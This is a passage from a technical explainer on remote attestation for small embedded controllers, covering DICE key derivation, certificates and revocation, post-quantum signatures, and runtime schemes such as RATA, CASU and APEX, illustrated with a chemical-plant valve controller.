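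An attacker can also install an old but genuine version of the firmware that has a known bug. Secure boot accepts it if the manufacturer's signature is still valid. Under DICE, the old version gets the same Alias Key as before and a correct certificate, but the certificate contains the old version's hash, so the server can refuse it.

### When a secret leaks

Code that runs with a secret can leak it, for example through a buffer overflow or by leaving a copy in memory. An attacker who obtains the valve controller's CDI can compute the private DeviceID on a laptop, use the hash of the approved checker to derive the matching Alias Key, and sign a certificate for it. The laptop can then answer every nonce correctly while the real controller runs any other code.

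Restarting the device does not end the impersonation, because the CDI is the same at every boot until Layer 0 changes. The Trusted Computing Group recommends fixing this by updating the First Measured Code, which produces a new CDI. The update also repairs the bug if that code caused the leak. But the old keys still work on the attacker's laptop, so the server has to stop accepting the old DeviceID, and somebody has to certify the new one.

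If only the Alias Key leaks, the attacker can impersonate this controller running this version of the firmware, but cannot compute the keys of any other version. Patching the firmware therefore also replaces the key. England and colleagues regard this as the main practical benefit of the scheme, because a manufacturer can restore trust in a hacked device remotely. After the patch, the server must also reject the old version.

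This recovery usually relies on the old firmware to download the new one, so malware on the valve controller could block the update. The server would detect the old hash in the certificate but could not force the update. England and colleagues say that a device needs recovery code in ROM, or in very well-protected memory, to recover without a technician.

### Sealing data to a version

Sealing means encrypting data so that only particular software on a particular device can decrypt it. The checker could seal its pressure limit before storing it in flash. Layer 0 can derive a sealing key from the CDI and the firmware hash D:

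K_D = KDF(CDI, "sealing" ‖ D)

As with TyTAN's storage, this keeps out malware but also a patched checker. The simplest alternative is to leave D out, but then every version would have the same key, as would any malware that replaced the firmware.

England and colleagues describe two compromises. One is a migration key for a pair of versions A and B:

K_{A,B} = KDF(CDI, "migrate" ‖ D_A ‖ D_B)

Layer 0 gives this key only to firmware whose hash is D_A or D_B. The old checker obtains its successor's hash, D_B, restarts to receive the key, and uses it to encrypt the pressure limit. The controller then starts the new checker, which receives the same key and decrypts the limit. The old checker must verify that D_B is the hash of an authorised version, because firmware with that hash can decrypt its data.

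The other compromise uses version numbers and the manufacturer's public key, P:

K_n = KDF(CDI, "family" ‖ n ‖ P)

Layer 0 checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, reads its version number, and provides the keys for that version and all earlier ones. Version 3 of the checker can read what version 2 stored, but if an attacker reinstalls version 2, that version cannot read anything version 3 sealed with its newest key. An attacker who can write to flash can still restore an older copy of data that version 3 sealed. Preventing that would take something like a counter that cannot go backwards.

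### Google's profile

The Trusted Computing Group leaves many choices open, and Google's *Open Profile for DICE* fills them in. It replaces the single measurement with five inputs:

- **Code**, a hash of the next program.
- **Configuration**, which records settings such as whether a debugging port is on.
- **Authority**, a hash that represents the keys allowed to approve software for this device.
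- **Mode**, one byte that distinguishes normal, debug, recovery and unconfigured operation.
- **Hidden**, an optional value that appears in no certificate.

From these, the profile derives two secrets. The Attestation CDI depends on all five inputs, and the optional Sealing CDI only on the last three:

CDI_Attest = KDF(UDS, H(code ‖ configuration ‖ authority ‖ mode ‖ hidden))

CDI_Seal = KDF(UDS, H(authority ‖ mode ‖ hidden))

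Each formula also includes a fixed label, so the two results would differ even with the same inputs. The Sealing CDI does not depend on the code, so the checker can still read its pressure limit after an update. The device therefore has to refuse unapproved code at boot, because malware would otherwise receive the same Sealing CDI. If the plant sold the valve controller, changing the hidden input would prevent the buyer's software from unsealing the plant's data.

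The profile also moves the stable identity one step down, to a key pair that DICE derives from the UDS itself. DICE uses this pair to sign a certificate for a second pair derived from the Attestation CDI. In the third boot of the valve controller, the key from the UDS would stay the same, and the certificate would contain the new hash of Layer 0. The server would recognise the device and could check whether the new Layer 0 is approved, so repairing Layer 0 would no longer change the controller's identity.

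In return, DICE has to create certificates and signatures, which Google estimates takes about 8 KB of ROM, excluding the cryptographic code. Microsoft's approach keeps that work out of the part that may be impossible to repair. The choice depends on which part is more likely to need fixing. For a controller that has to last 20 years in a chemical plant, being able to repair Layer 0 without a recall seems worth 8 KB.

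Google's profile can also run as firmware on chips that already have standard DICE, using the CDI in place of the UDS. That firmware must never change, because a new version would get a new CDI and its certificates would no longer match those from the factory.

### Moving the secrets out of firmware

In all these designs, each layer handles its own secrets and must erase them correctly. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Protection Environment* (2024), a draft for public comment, describes a separate service that does this instead. The CDIs, private keys and sealing keys stay inside the service. Other software sends it commands, such as to derive the next program's secrets, certify a key, sign a message or seal data.

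The service identifies each program's secrets by a context handle, which can be either an index into the service's table or the secrets themselves in encrypted form. Each handle is valid for one use in one session, and the service issues a new one for the next command. If malware copies a handle that the checker has already used, the copy will not work.

On the valve controller, Layer 1 would send the safety office's nonce to the service and receive a signature. Malware that took over Layer 1 could also request signatures, and according to the draft, the service does not fully make up for vulnerable firmware. But the malware could not copy the Alias Key to a laptop and keep impersonating the controller after the plant had removed it.

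The service needs hardware to isolate it from the software it serves, such as a separate security processor or a protected mode of the main processor. The 16-bit valve controller has neither. Trusted Firmware-M's *DICE Protection Environment* documents an open-source version for larger Arm microcontrollers. That version creates the certificates and keeps them in its own working memory.

The Trusted Computing Group announced the specification in January 2025 in *New computing specification secures sensitive information while enhancing device performance*, which lists Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, as an early user. These chips have much more room for a separate service than the controller in a valve does, and the benefits for very small controllers are still mostly hypothetical.

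### Code size and boot time

England and colleagues note that in the simplest case the trusted core is little more than an HMAC function. Complete implementations are larger. Tao and colleagues measured DICE-star on their STM32 chip and compared it with a conventional, hand-written version:

| | Hand-written | DICE-star |
|---|---|---|
| Boot time, DICE | 786 ms | 689 ms |
| Boot time, Layer 0 | 313 ms | 208 ms |
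| Code size, DICE | 72 KB | 68 KB |
| Code size, Layer 0 | 92 KB | 92 KB |

DICE-star is an attempt to get DICE and Layer 0 right before they reach a chip, because bugs in them are so hard to repair later. Tao and colleagues proved that the main parts compute the correct results, contain no memory errors and leak nothing through their timing. DICE is 205 lines of C and Layer 0 is 5,051, much of it for certificates. The proof does not cover the bootloader or the STM32-specific code, which together add 815 lines of C and 38 of assembly. It also excludes attacks that disturb the hardware.

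The paper attributes the verified version's time savings to its signature algorithm and certificate code, both of which differ from the unverified version's. The verification did not cause the speedup, but it also did not make the code slower or larger.

DICE-star checks the manufacturer's signature on Layer 0 in addition to measuring Layer 0, which accounts for part of the 689 milliseconds for DICE. Even so, 689 milliseconds at 480 MHz is about 330 million cycles, more than 30 times what an MSP430 needs for an elliptic-curve key exchange. The chip may have been running below its top speed during boot, or much of the time may have gone into something other than cryptography. An optimized version would probably start faster.

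The code size matters more for the valve controller. DICE-star's two parts total 160 KB, five times the controller's program memory. However, the test chip had 2 MB, so Tao and colleagues had little reason to keep the code small.

A version without signatures could fit. It would need only a hash function and HMAC, for which VRASED uses about 4.5 KB. Layer 0 would derive a secret key for Layer 1,

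K₁ = KDF(CDI, FWID)

and the controller would answer a nonce n with HMAC(K₁, n). At VRASED's speed, measuring a 4 KB Layer 0 and 32 KB of firmware would take about 4 seconds at each boot. Answering a request would then take roughly 50 milliseconds, if it takes as long as SMART's shortest measurement.

As with any MAC, whoever runs the server could forge the answers. Someone must also calculate K₁ for each new firmware version, and in the simplest arrangement the manufacturer does this with a database of every device's UDS. England and colleagues advise against such a database because it would be a single point of attack. They propose that the server instead encrypt a secret seed with the public DeviceID, so that only Layer 0 can read it and derive the shared key, but the device then needs the elliptic-curve code again.

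## How a verifier comes to trust a controller's report

A DICE signature means little to a verifier unless the verifier has reason to believe that the DeviceID behind it belongs to a genuine controller. That reason is a certificate for the DeviceID key, signed by someone at the factory who had the chip in front of them.

*RFC 9334* defines roles for the parties involved in attestation. The valve controller is the Attester, which produces evidence. The manufacturer is the Endorser, which vouches for the device and its keys. The firmware's author supplies reference values, which are the hashes of approved software. The office's server is the Verifier. The Relying Party acts on the server's result, such as the plant control system that decides whether to keep sending commands to this valve. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2024) uses nearly the same roles, except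 that the Endorser also supplies the reference values.

One server can judge evidence for many Relying Parties. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) calls it unrealistic to expect every Relying Party to judge complex evidence itself.

### From the factory to the valve

A report from the valve controller begins with three steps in the factory:

1. The chip maker gives the chip its UDS. A machine on the production line can write it, or the chip can generate it internally so that nobody outside ever knows it.
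2. The maker installs Layer 0 and starts the chip. Layer 0 derives the DeviceID key pair and outputs the public key.
3. The maker signs a certificate for that public key.

After that, Layer 0 certifies the Alias Key at every boot, and the firmware uses that key to sign the office's nonces.

The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026), a draft for public review, requires the maker to certify the device's initial identity key and to bind it to the device during manufacturing. The office receives three signatures:

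C₁ = Sign(K_M, PK_D ‖ device identity ‖ H(Layer 0))

C₂ = Sign(K_D, PK_A ‖ FWID ‖ flags)

σ = Sign(K_A, n)

K_M is the maker's private signing key. K_D and PK_D are the private and public halves of the DeviceID, K_A and PK_A are those of the Alias Key, and n is the nonce. The maker usually puts one or more further certificates between its main key and C₁ so it can keep the main key offline.

The server needs only the maker's public key to start, because each certificate supplies the key for the next check. It then compares the measurements with its reference values. Each check blocks a different fraud:

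| Check | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| n is the nonce the server just sent | An attacker replays an answer from before the infection |
| PK_A verifies σ | Anyone can copy the certificates and pose as the controller |
| PK_D verifies C₂ | Malware writes its own certificate with the approved FWID |
| The maker's key verifies C₁ | A laptop invents a DeviceID |
| Layer 0's hash is acceptable | A known bug in an old Layer 0 lets malware falsify the FWID |
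| The FWID is acceptable | A genuine controller runs any firmware at all |

The server also has to read the flags. The July 2026 review draft of the next version of the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* defines flags for states such as recovery mode or an available debugger. A second field, the mask, shows which flags carry information. A debug flag of zero means that debugging is off only if the mask covers that flag. Otherwise, the server can't tell whether a debugger is available.

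Certificates normally expire, but a cheap controller has no trustworthy clock for dating them. The Trusted Computing Group therefore allows such devices to set the expiry date to the last second of 9999, which by convention means that the certificate has no defined end. Because these certificates don't expire, the verifier has to withdraw trust explicitly.

### Shared keys and their forgers

SMART and TyTAN authenticate reports with a MAC, so they don't need these certificates, but anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one. If the plant's insurer and a government inspector also want to check the valve, they need the office's key too, and then any of the three could have produced a given report.

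Giving each verifier V its own key helps:

K_V = KDF(K, V)

When a verifier V requests a report, the attestation code in ROM can compute that verifier's key, K_V, from the device's key K. The insurer and the inspector then have different keys, so the insurer cannot forge a report to the inspector. Whoever issued the keys can still forge one. The inspector also cannot use a report to convince anyone else, because the inspector could have forged it.

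Another option is for the maker's server to keep K, check the MAC and sign a statement of the result. The controller shows this statement to anyone who asks, as a traveller shows a passport, so *RFC 9334* calls this the passport model. Everyone then has to trust the maker's server, which holds a secret for every device and has to stay online.

With key pairs, adding a verifier doesn't increase the risk of forgery, because the verifier needs only public keys, which can't be used to forge reports. This seems worth a second of signing time when the controller's operator may want to mislead the inspector.

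### Who could invent a controller

Key pairs reduce the number of possible forgers but do not eliminate them. Anyone who knows the UDS of one valve controller can impersonate that controller running any firmware, because the hash of Layer 0 is not secret. Anyone who holds K_M can generate a key pair and sign a certificate for a controller that does not exist. If chips generate their own UDS, the maker at least has no database of these secrets that someone could steal.

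The plant can limit the damage by certifying the controller's key itself when it installs the device. The Trusted Computing Group calls the result a local identity, in contrast to the initial identity from the factory. Someone who later steals K_M cannot add invented controllers to the plant's own list. The inspector could keep a separate list for the same reason.

A certificate identifies a chip but doesn't show which pipe it is bolted to. An operator could keep a genuine controller with the approved checker in a drawer, connected to the network, and drive the valve with something else. Someone has to check on site that the certified controller drives the valve, for example by sending it a command and watching the valve move.

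Even then, no certificate can show that the maker designed the chip properly or kept K_M safe. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that part of the trust has to come from design reviews, audits of the manufacturing process and physical security.

### Reference values and firmware updates

A hash is meaningless to the verifier until somebody endorses it. The firmware's author does this by signing a manifest that links each hash to a product and version. The verifier can search its manifests by hash, or by vendor, model and version.

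The maker could instead put the reference values into C₁, but it would have to know them when it issued the certificate. That works for code that never changes. A separate manifest is more practical for the checker, and the certificate can contain a web address where the server finds the manifest.

Suppose the firmware author fixes a bug and releases version 2.2. The office should add the new hash to its list before any controller installs the update, or the server will reject the controllers that have installed it. At the next boot after the update, Layer 0 writes the new FWID into C₂, and the server accepts it. Once the rollout ends, the office removes the hash of version 2.1. Any controller that missed the update then fails the check, even if nobody has tampered with it.

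Maintaining lists of hashes is tedious. The office could instead use the certificate's security version number field and accept any firmware numbered 7 or higher. This is safe only if the server recognises the hash of Layer 0 and knows that this Layer 0 checks the author's signature on the firmware before issuing the certificate. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG DICE Concise Evidence Binding for SPDM* (2024) points out that DICE doesn't require a layer to authenticate the next one first. If Layer 0 copies the number from the firmware image without checking the signature, malware can carry the number 99 and be accepted. The firmware's hash needs no signature check, because Layer 0 computes it itself.

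### Withdrawing trust from a leaked key

Certificate authorities publish revocation lists, which normally identify each withdrawn certificate by its issuer and serial number. This works badly for a leaked Alias Key because Layer 0 reissues C₂ at every boot, possibly with a new serial number, and sends it over the network unencrypted. A thief who has the private key can copy the latest C₂ and keep using the key.

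The Trusted Computing Group's 2026 draft also allows a revocation list to contain measurements. The server then rejects every certificate with a matching measurement, whatever its serial number. An entry for version 2.1 blocks the thief, but also every legitimate controller running that version. That is appropriate if the bug that leaked one key could leak the others. If only one controller's key was stolen, the office can block that public key on its own server and update that controller.

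A valve controller at a remote pumping station might connect to the office once a month. This does not delay revocation, because the server can reject the valve's certificate without the device's cooperation. Revocation is harder when the party checking the certificate is also offline. For example, a pump controller next to the valve might accept its messages over a local cable. If the pump has an old revocation list and the valve's certificates never expire, the pump could keep accepting those messages after the valve's certificate is revoked.

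Under the passport model, the office's server can issue the valve controller a signed result that is valid for, say, 30 days, and the pump rejects anything older. A thief can then deceive the pump for at most 30 days after the office learns of the leak. But the pump needs a reliable clock, and if the station loses its connection for 31 days, the pump will reject a legitimate valve controller. A shorter validity period gives the thief less time but makes this failure more likely.

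Refusing a key is easier than replacing it, especially when the key is a leaked DeviceID, because somebody has to certify the new one. A signature from the old key isn't enough, since the thief could also produce one. A maker that knows the UDS could calculate the new public key in advance. Otherwise a technician may have to visit the device, unless the chip follows Google's profile, in which a key derived from the UDS signs a certificate for each new Layer 0.

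Putting Layer 0 in ROM protects it from tampering, but its hash then cannot change, and neither can the CDI or the DeviceID. If Layer 0's secret leaks, the office can only revoke the controller and replace the chip.

### What the evidence establishes

When every check passes, the verifier can conclude that a known Layer 0 on the chip whose key the maker certified has loaded code with the hash h and given it the Alias Key since the last reset. It can also conclude that something with access to the Alias Key has just received the nonce.

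This is weaker than "the valve runs a certified checker" in two ways. First, the code may have changed since it was loaded. The 2026 draft has a flag for firmware that is not measured after loading, and it asks devices to report the period in which a change could have escaped detection. Second, h does not show that the code is correct, or even that it contains a checker.

Suppose an engineer has proved that the checker never opens the valve while the measured pressure is above the limit. The proof is usually about the source code, which a person can read, while the controller runs a binary that a compiler produced from it. The office therefore needs a signed statement that connects them:

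(hash of the source, hash of the proof, compiler and settings, h)

The signer could be a certification body. The Trusted Computing Group calls such a statement an endorsed value, meaning a property that an Endorser asserts and for which the device produces no matching evidence. The controller proves that it loaded h, but the office relies on the certifier for what h is. The office also has to read the theorem to check that it states the right pressure rule, because a flawless proof of the wrong rule is no help.

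One way for the certifier to justify the link between source and binary is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same binary, byte for byte. Compilers often include the date, folder names or an arbitrary file order in their output, so the build has to be set up to prevent these differences. The inspector can then rebuild the firmware, hash it and compare the result with h, without trusting the maker's computers. But the hashes will also match if both builds used the same faulty compiler.

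CompCert, the best-known verified compiler for C, addresses that problem with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it generates behaves as the source does. It supports Arm and RISC-V processors, which would suit larger motor controllers, but not the MSP430. The proof ends at assembly code, so the tools that turn this into the final binary still need to be trusted or checked.

For a 1 KB checker, it may be simplest to examine the binary directly. MSP430 instructions are 2, 4 or 6 bytes long, so the checker has between about 170 and 512 of them. An expert could compare these with the source by hand, or prove that the machine code follows the rule, and the compiler would then not have to be trusted. Doing the same for all 32 KB of firmware would take far more work.

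The FWID normally covers the whole firmware, but the proof covers only the checker. One certificate can hold several measurements, an arrangement the Trusted Computing Group suggests for firmware with parts from different vendors. Layer 0 could therefore report one hash for the checker and another for everything else. An update to the network software would then leave the checker's hash unchanged, and the certifier would not have to repeat its work. The separate hash is useful only if the hardware stops the rest of the firmware from altering the checker or reaching the valve. On a chip without that protection, the office has to judge all 32 KB.

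### Carrying the evidence with SPDM

DICE defines how a device builds its evidence but does not prescribe a single way to send it. One option is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a protocol from the industry standards body DMTF that lets one component request another's certificates and measurements. SPDM is now also an international standard, published as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*, which covers authentication, firmware measurement and secure sessions.

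The Trusted Computing Group published its rules for carrying DICE evidence over SPDM in January 2024 and dates the latest update to 5 September 2025. In the 2024 edition, the software that answers SPDM requests must be part of a DICE layer. It sends the certificates that the lower layers created at boot. It can also measure other components, list the results in a manifest and sign them with its Alias Key.

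A device can store several certificate chains in numbered slots. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a manufacturer, an equipment builder and a reseller each certifying the same DeviceID under their own authority. Only the chain in slot 0 has to come from a secure manufacturing environment. On the valve controller, the chip maker could fill slot 0, the valve builder slot 1 and the plant slot 2. Each could then check the device without relying on the other two, and all the chains would end in the same Alias Key certificate.

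Several formats exist for this evidence. Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* wraps the same kind of evidence in a signed token, and D'Amato (2025) describes how to convert DICE and SPDM evidence into a common form so that a server can evaluate both. This work seems aimed at larger devices than a valve controller. OpenPRoT, a project for open-source root-of-trust firmware, accepts the SPDM evidence format but requires hardware to support at least P-384, an elliptic curve with 384-bit numbers. Most small devices use 256-bit curves, and a 16-bit processor that needs a second for a 256-bit operation would need several seconds for a 384-bit one.

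### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate a private key from the corresponding elliptic-curve public key. If one appears during the 20 years that a valve controller may be in service, its owner could compute K_M from the maker's public key and invent controllers at will. The US standards institute NIST published two replacement signature schemes in 2024. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Both have much larger signatures. The last column gives the total for the valve controller's report, which contains two public keys and three signatures:

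| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Whole report (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve, 256-bit | 64 | 64 | 320 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 9,884 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 13,831 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 23,632 |

The names and other fields in the certificates would add a little more. Over a serial line at 9,600 bits per second, with 10 bits sent per byte, the ML-DSA-44 report takes about 10 seconds and the elliptic-curve version takes a third of a second. The server could store the certificates after the first exchange and then request only the signature σ, which takes 2.5 seconds to send.

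Memory is the tighter limit on the valve controller. C₁ would take up 3,732 bytes, or 11% of its program memory. Layer 0 has to build C₂, which is just as large, in working memory, and some MSP430 chips have only 4 KB of working memory or less. Fast ML-DSA code needs tens of kilobytes of it, and even versions designed to save memory need several kilobytes.

Larger controllers can sign with ML-DSA. Optimised ML-DSA-44 code on a 32-bit Cortex-M4 takes a few million cycles per signature on average, or tens of milliseconds at 100 MHz. The time varies between signatures because the algorithm discards unsuitable attempts and starts again, so a control loop has to be able to interrupt signing. SLH-DSA-128s takes billions of cycles to sign, which is too slow for the controller, but the maker could still use it to sign C₁, which the controller only stores.

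A controller can also avoid regenerating its keys at every boot. The Trusted Computing Group's 2026 draft describes generating a key pair once and storing it encrypted with a key derived from the measurements. Changed firmware gets a different encryption key, so it cannot recover the stored pair. This approach also requires a way to detect changes to the stored data.

No known quantum attack threatens a MAC with a 256-bit key. If a plant wants to keep using its 16-bit valve controllers after quantum computers can break elliptic-curve cryptography, it may have to return to shared keys, with a server that the inspector and the operator both trust to check the controllers' answers.

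## Code that changes or is hijacked after it was measured

The valve controller's certificates show the safety office which code the controller loaded at its last reset. A fresh measurement shows which code was in memory when the office asked. An attacker can misuse the valve even when both are correct. The attacker can rewrite program memory after one measurement and restore it before the next. The attacker can also exploit a bug that makes approved code run in the wrong order, which leaves program memory and its hash unchanged.

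Hardware that monitors program memory can detect or prevent changes to it. It cannot detect when approved code executes in an unintended order. Detecting that requires a record of the path the processor took.

### The gap between two measurements

Suppose the office measures the valve controller every midnight. Malware arrives at 9:00, opens the valve at 10:00 and restores the approved program at 11:00. The next midnight measurement then matches the approved program. For a device that reports repeatedly, the time-of-check to time-of-use gap covers all the time between reports.

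Malware does not need to know the schedule. The office's request arrives through network software that malware may control, so the malware can clean up before calling the attestation code. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of electricity meters that report false consumption for weeks and reinstall the genuine program just before each check.

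Measuring more often is too expensive. To catch all such malware, the controller would have to start a new measurement before the fastest malware could arrive, act and leave. The share of processor time left for normal work is then

U < C_mal / (C_mal + C_att)

where C_mal is the number of cycles that this malware needs and C_att is the number for one measurement. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon assume 1 million cycles for the malware and 3.6 million to measure 4 KB, which leaves less than 22% for normal work. On the valve controller, with 32 KB to measure, it would be about 3%. Real malware could also be much faster, because a few instructions are enough to switch an output pin.

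The same paper defines what a solution must achieve. The verifier chooses a time t₀ and later requests a report at time t. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts a report for the approved program M even though program memory differed from M at some moment between t₀ and t. SMART, VRASED and scheduled measurement do not meet this requirement.

### RATA: recording the last change

RATA adds a small hardware monitor to VRASED. The monitor detects every write to program memory, by the processor or by direct memory access (DMA), and keeps a record called the Latest Modification Time. The record lies inside the measured region, so the MAC covers it. If software tries to write to the record, the chip resets.

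In the version for chips with a secure clock, the monitor copies the current time into the record at every change. The server checks the MAC and then checks that the recorded time is no later than the last authorised update. Malware cannot remove itself without leaving a trace, because erasing code also updates the recorded time.

Few cheap controllers have such a clock, as *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) notes. The second version of RATA therefore uses the server's nonces to mark time. After a change, the monitor waits for the next authenticated request and copies that request's nonce into the record. If nothing has changed, the old nonce stays there:

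| Request | Nonce | Since the previous request | Nonce in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | n₁ | The plant installed an update | n₁ |
| Tuesday | n₂ | Nothing changed | n₁ |
| Wednesday | n₃ | Malware came and left | n₃ |
| Thursday | n₄ | Nothing changed | n₃ |

On Wednesday, the server can tell that something wrote to program memory after Tuesday's measurement, but not exactly when. This works only if the controller authenticates requests. Otherwise, the malware could restore the approved program and call the attestation code with n₁, which would put the old nonce back in the record. The server must also never reuse a nonce.

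Both versions update the record at every reset, because someone who reprograms the chip through a cable has to restart it. A power cut therefore leaves the same trace as an attack with a cable. The office would have to compare restarts with the plant's power records, and should visit any controller that often restarts without explanation.

RATA also makes attestation faster. Once the server has a correct report on the whole program, later reports need to cover only the record, which is 32 bytes in the clockless version. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon found that this takes roughly 45 milliseconds at 8 MHz, about a tenth of the time needed to measure 4 KB. A full measurement of the valve controller takes 3.6 seconds. A motor with a 100-microsecond control loop would still miss 450 corrections in 45 milliseconds.

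The record also helps a plant with many controllers, where malware could hop from one device to another to stay ahead of the checks. If controller i reports no change since time aᵢ, and the server sent its request at time rᵢ, then all the controllers were clean at once during the interval

(max aᵢ, min rᵢ)

Suppose one valve's code has not changed since 9:00 and another's since 11:00, and the server sent both requests at 14:00. Both valves were then clean from 11:00 to 14:00. If the latest change came after the earliest request, there is no such shared period, and the server cannot rule out that malware moved between the valves.

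### CASU: blocking the change

RATA reports a rewrite only after it has happened, and by then the valve may have opened. CASU, also an extension of VRASED, prevents the rewrite. Let R be the region that holds the approved program and T the trusted update code in ROM. The hardware enforces two rules:

write to R ∧ PC ∉ T → reset

PC ∉ R ∧ PC ∉ T → reset

PC is the program counter. The first rule also protects the addresses that define R and the table the processor uses to find its interrupt handlers. The second rule stops an attacker from placing new code in working memory and running it there.

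An update goes through four steps:

1. The server sends the new program S, which includes a version number and a nonce, together with the token HMAC(K, 0 ‖ S).
2. The running program saves S in an unused part of flash memory and calls the trusted code.
3. The trusted code checks that the version number is higher than the current one, and recomputes the token.
4. If both checks succeed, the trusted code makes R point to the new program and replaces the interrupt table. It then computes the acknowledgement HMAC(K, 1 ‖ version ‖ nonce) and starts the new program, which sends the acknowledgement to the server.

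The 0 and 1 prevent an attacker from passing off one kind of message as the other. A flag in flash marks step 4 as unfinished, so the trusted code repeats the step if the power fails partway through.

The acknowledgement replaces regular attestation because it shows that the controller installed S, and the two rules keep S unchanged until the next authorised update. A faulty or hijacked running program could fail to pass on an update, but the server would detect the missing acknowledgement.

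Keeping the old program until the new one is ready requires enough flash for both. *CASU* assumes at least 8 KB of flash and programs that are usually smaller than 2 KB. The valve controller's firmware fills all 32 KB of its flash, so the controller would need a chip with twice as much.

The resets are a larger problem. If an attacker finds a bug that makes the processor jump outside R, CASU resets the controller instead of letting the attacker's code run. The attacker can trigger the bug again after each reset, so the valve may be unable to open when it has to relieve pressure.

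CASU uses a shared key and reports that creating and checking public-key signatures were both impractical on the MSP430 in its experiments. This is more pessimistic than the 9 million cycles for an elliptic-curve key exchange would suggest, and it strengthens the case for shared keys on the 16-bit valve controller.

### Measuring a running program on an ordinary chip

RATA and CASU need changes to the chip. Hristozov, Heyszl and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Runtime Attestation for Tiny IoT Devices*, extend DICE with features that many 32-bit microcontrollers already have: a standard memory protection unit and a privileged processor mode. Their method works as follows:

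1. After a reset, boot code measures a small core program and derives a secret K₀ from the UDS and this measurement. It locks the UDS and uses the memory protection unit to close off K₀.
2. The core starts the application without privileges, so the application cannot change the protection settings.
3. When the application receives a nonce, it triggers a software interrupt, which makes the processor enter the core in privileged mode.
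4. The core hashes the application and the interrupt handlers. It derives a key pair from K₀ and signs the hashes and the nonce.
5. The core closes off the private key, erases its traces and returns to the application.

Higher-priority interrupts can pause the measurement. This is safe because the boot code has made all interrupt handlers read-only, and the application cannot run again until the core has finished. A motor's control loop could therefore keep running during attestation if it were in one of these handlers.

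Hristozov and colleagues built the method on an 80 MHz Arm Cortex-M4. The boot code and core together take up less than 12 KB. Measuring 1,011 KB and signing the result takes 2.12 seconds, including 0.65 seconds for signing. At that speed, a 32 KB program would take about 0.7 seconds, nearly all of it for signing.

Each report describes the program at the time the report is made, so the method can reveal changes after boot that ordinary DICE misses. Malware can still avoid detection between requests by restoring the application before triggering the interrupt. The core would also have to control the chip's DMA controller, because DMA bypasses the memory protection unit on these processors and could otherwise read the private key.

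### APEX: proving that the checker ran

The office can know that the checker has been in memory all month without knowing whether it ever ran. A proof of execution is evidence that particular code ran to completion and produced a given output. In *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019), De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues designed a way to produce one on an MSP430. They first called the design VAPE and then published it as *APEX* (2020).

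SMART measures code and then jumps to it, which shows only that the code started. A reset could stop the checker halfway, or DMA could change its result. APEX runs the code first and measures it afterwards, while a hardware monitor keeps a one-bit flag, EXEC, that no software can write:

1. The server sends a nonce n, the first and last addresses of the checker, and the first and last addresses of the region for its output.
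2. Ordinary software on the controller writes these values to a reserved area called the metadata, and jumps to the checker's first instruction. At that moment, the hardware sets EXEC to 1.
3. The checker runs to its last instruction and writes its result to the output region.
4. Ordinary software calls VRASED's attestation code, which computes

H = HMAC(KDF(K, n), checker ‖ output ‖ metadata)

5. The server receives H and the output. It computes the same value from its own copy of the checker, with EXEC equal to 1 in the metadata, and compares the two.

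Ordinary software performs steps 2 and 4 and may be malicious, but any cheating clears the EXEC flag, which can return to 1 only if the checker starts again from its first instruction.

| Event that sets EXEC to 0 | What malware could do otherwise |
|---|---|
| A write to the checker's code | Run an altered checker and restore the approved one before step 4 |
| Entering the checker after its first instruction, or leaving before its last | Run only the instruction that opens the valve |
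| An interrupt during the run | Change intermediate results or resume at a different instruction |
| DMA activity during the run | Change the checker's data |
| A write to the output by DMA or by any other code | Replace the result |
| A write to the metadata | Attach a new nonce to an old run |
| A reset | Claim that an unfinished run was complete |

The flag does not protect the checker's input. APEX has no separate input region, so malware could place a false pressure reading in working memory before the run, and EXEC would still be 1. The checker therefore has to read the pressure directly from the sensor, whose address is part of the measured code. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built a fire sensor this way, with one function that reads the temperature and humidity and another that sounds the alarm. Adapting the existing code took about 30 extra lines of C.

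APEX doesn't slow the checker down, but measuring 8 KB afterwards takes about 900 milliseconds at 8 MHz, so a report on a 1 KB checker should take about 150 milliseconds. An interrupt during the run clears the flag without resetting the chip, so urgent work can still go ahead, but the run can no longer be proved. Long runs are therefore difficult to prove. For example, the function that sounds the fire alarm keeps the buzzer on for 2 seconds, and any interrupt in that time invalidates the evidence.

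The proof also doesn't cover bugs in the checker. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues leave these to the server, which can search the code with automated tests or prove it correct before sending it. AI systems that are good at finding software flaws make this search easier for both the office and an attacker, so not having found a bug yet is becoming weaker evidence that there is none. This strengthens the case for keeping the trusted code small enough to prove correct, instead of only testing it.

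### Approved code on a wrong path

The valve controller's firmware is mostly C, which does not stop a program from writing past the end of a buffer. Suppose the checker copies each incoming command into a 16-byte buffer, and an attacker sends 40 bytes. The extra bytes can overwrite the return address on the stack and send the processor to the instruction that opens the valve, skipping the pressure test. Program memory has not changed, so RATA, CASU and the hash in a DICE certificate do not detect the attack. APEX may accept the run too, because the processor never left the checker's code.

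Control-flow attestation gives the verifier evidence of the path that the processor took. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, divide a program into blocks, each of which ends at a branch, and compute a running hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, Nᵢ), with h₀ = 0

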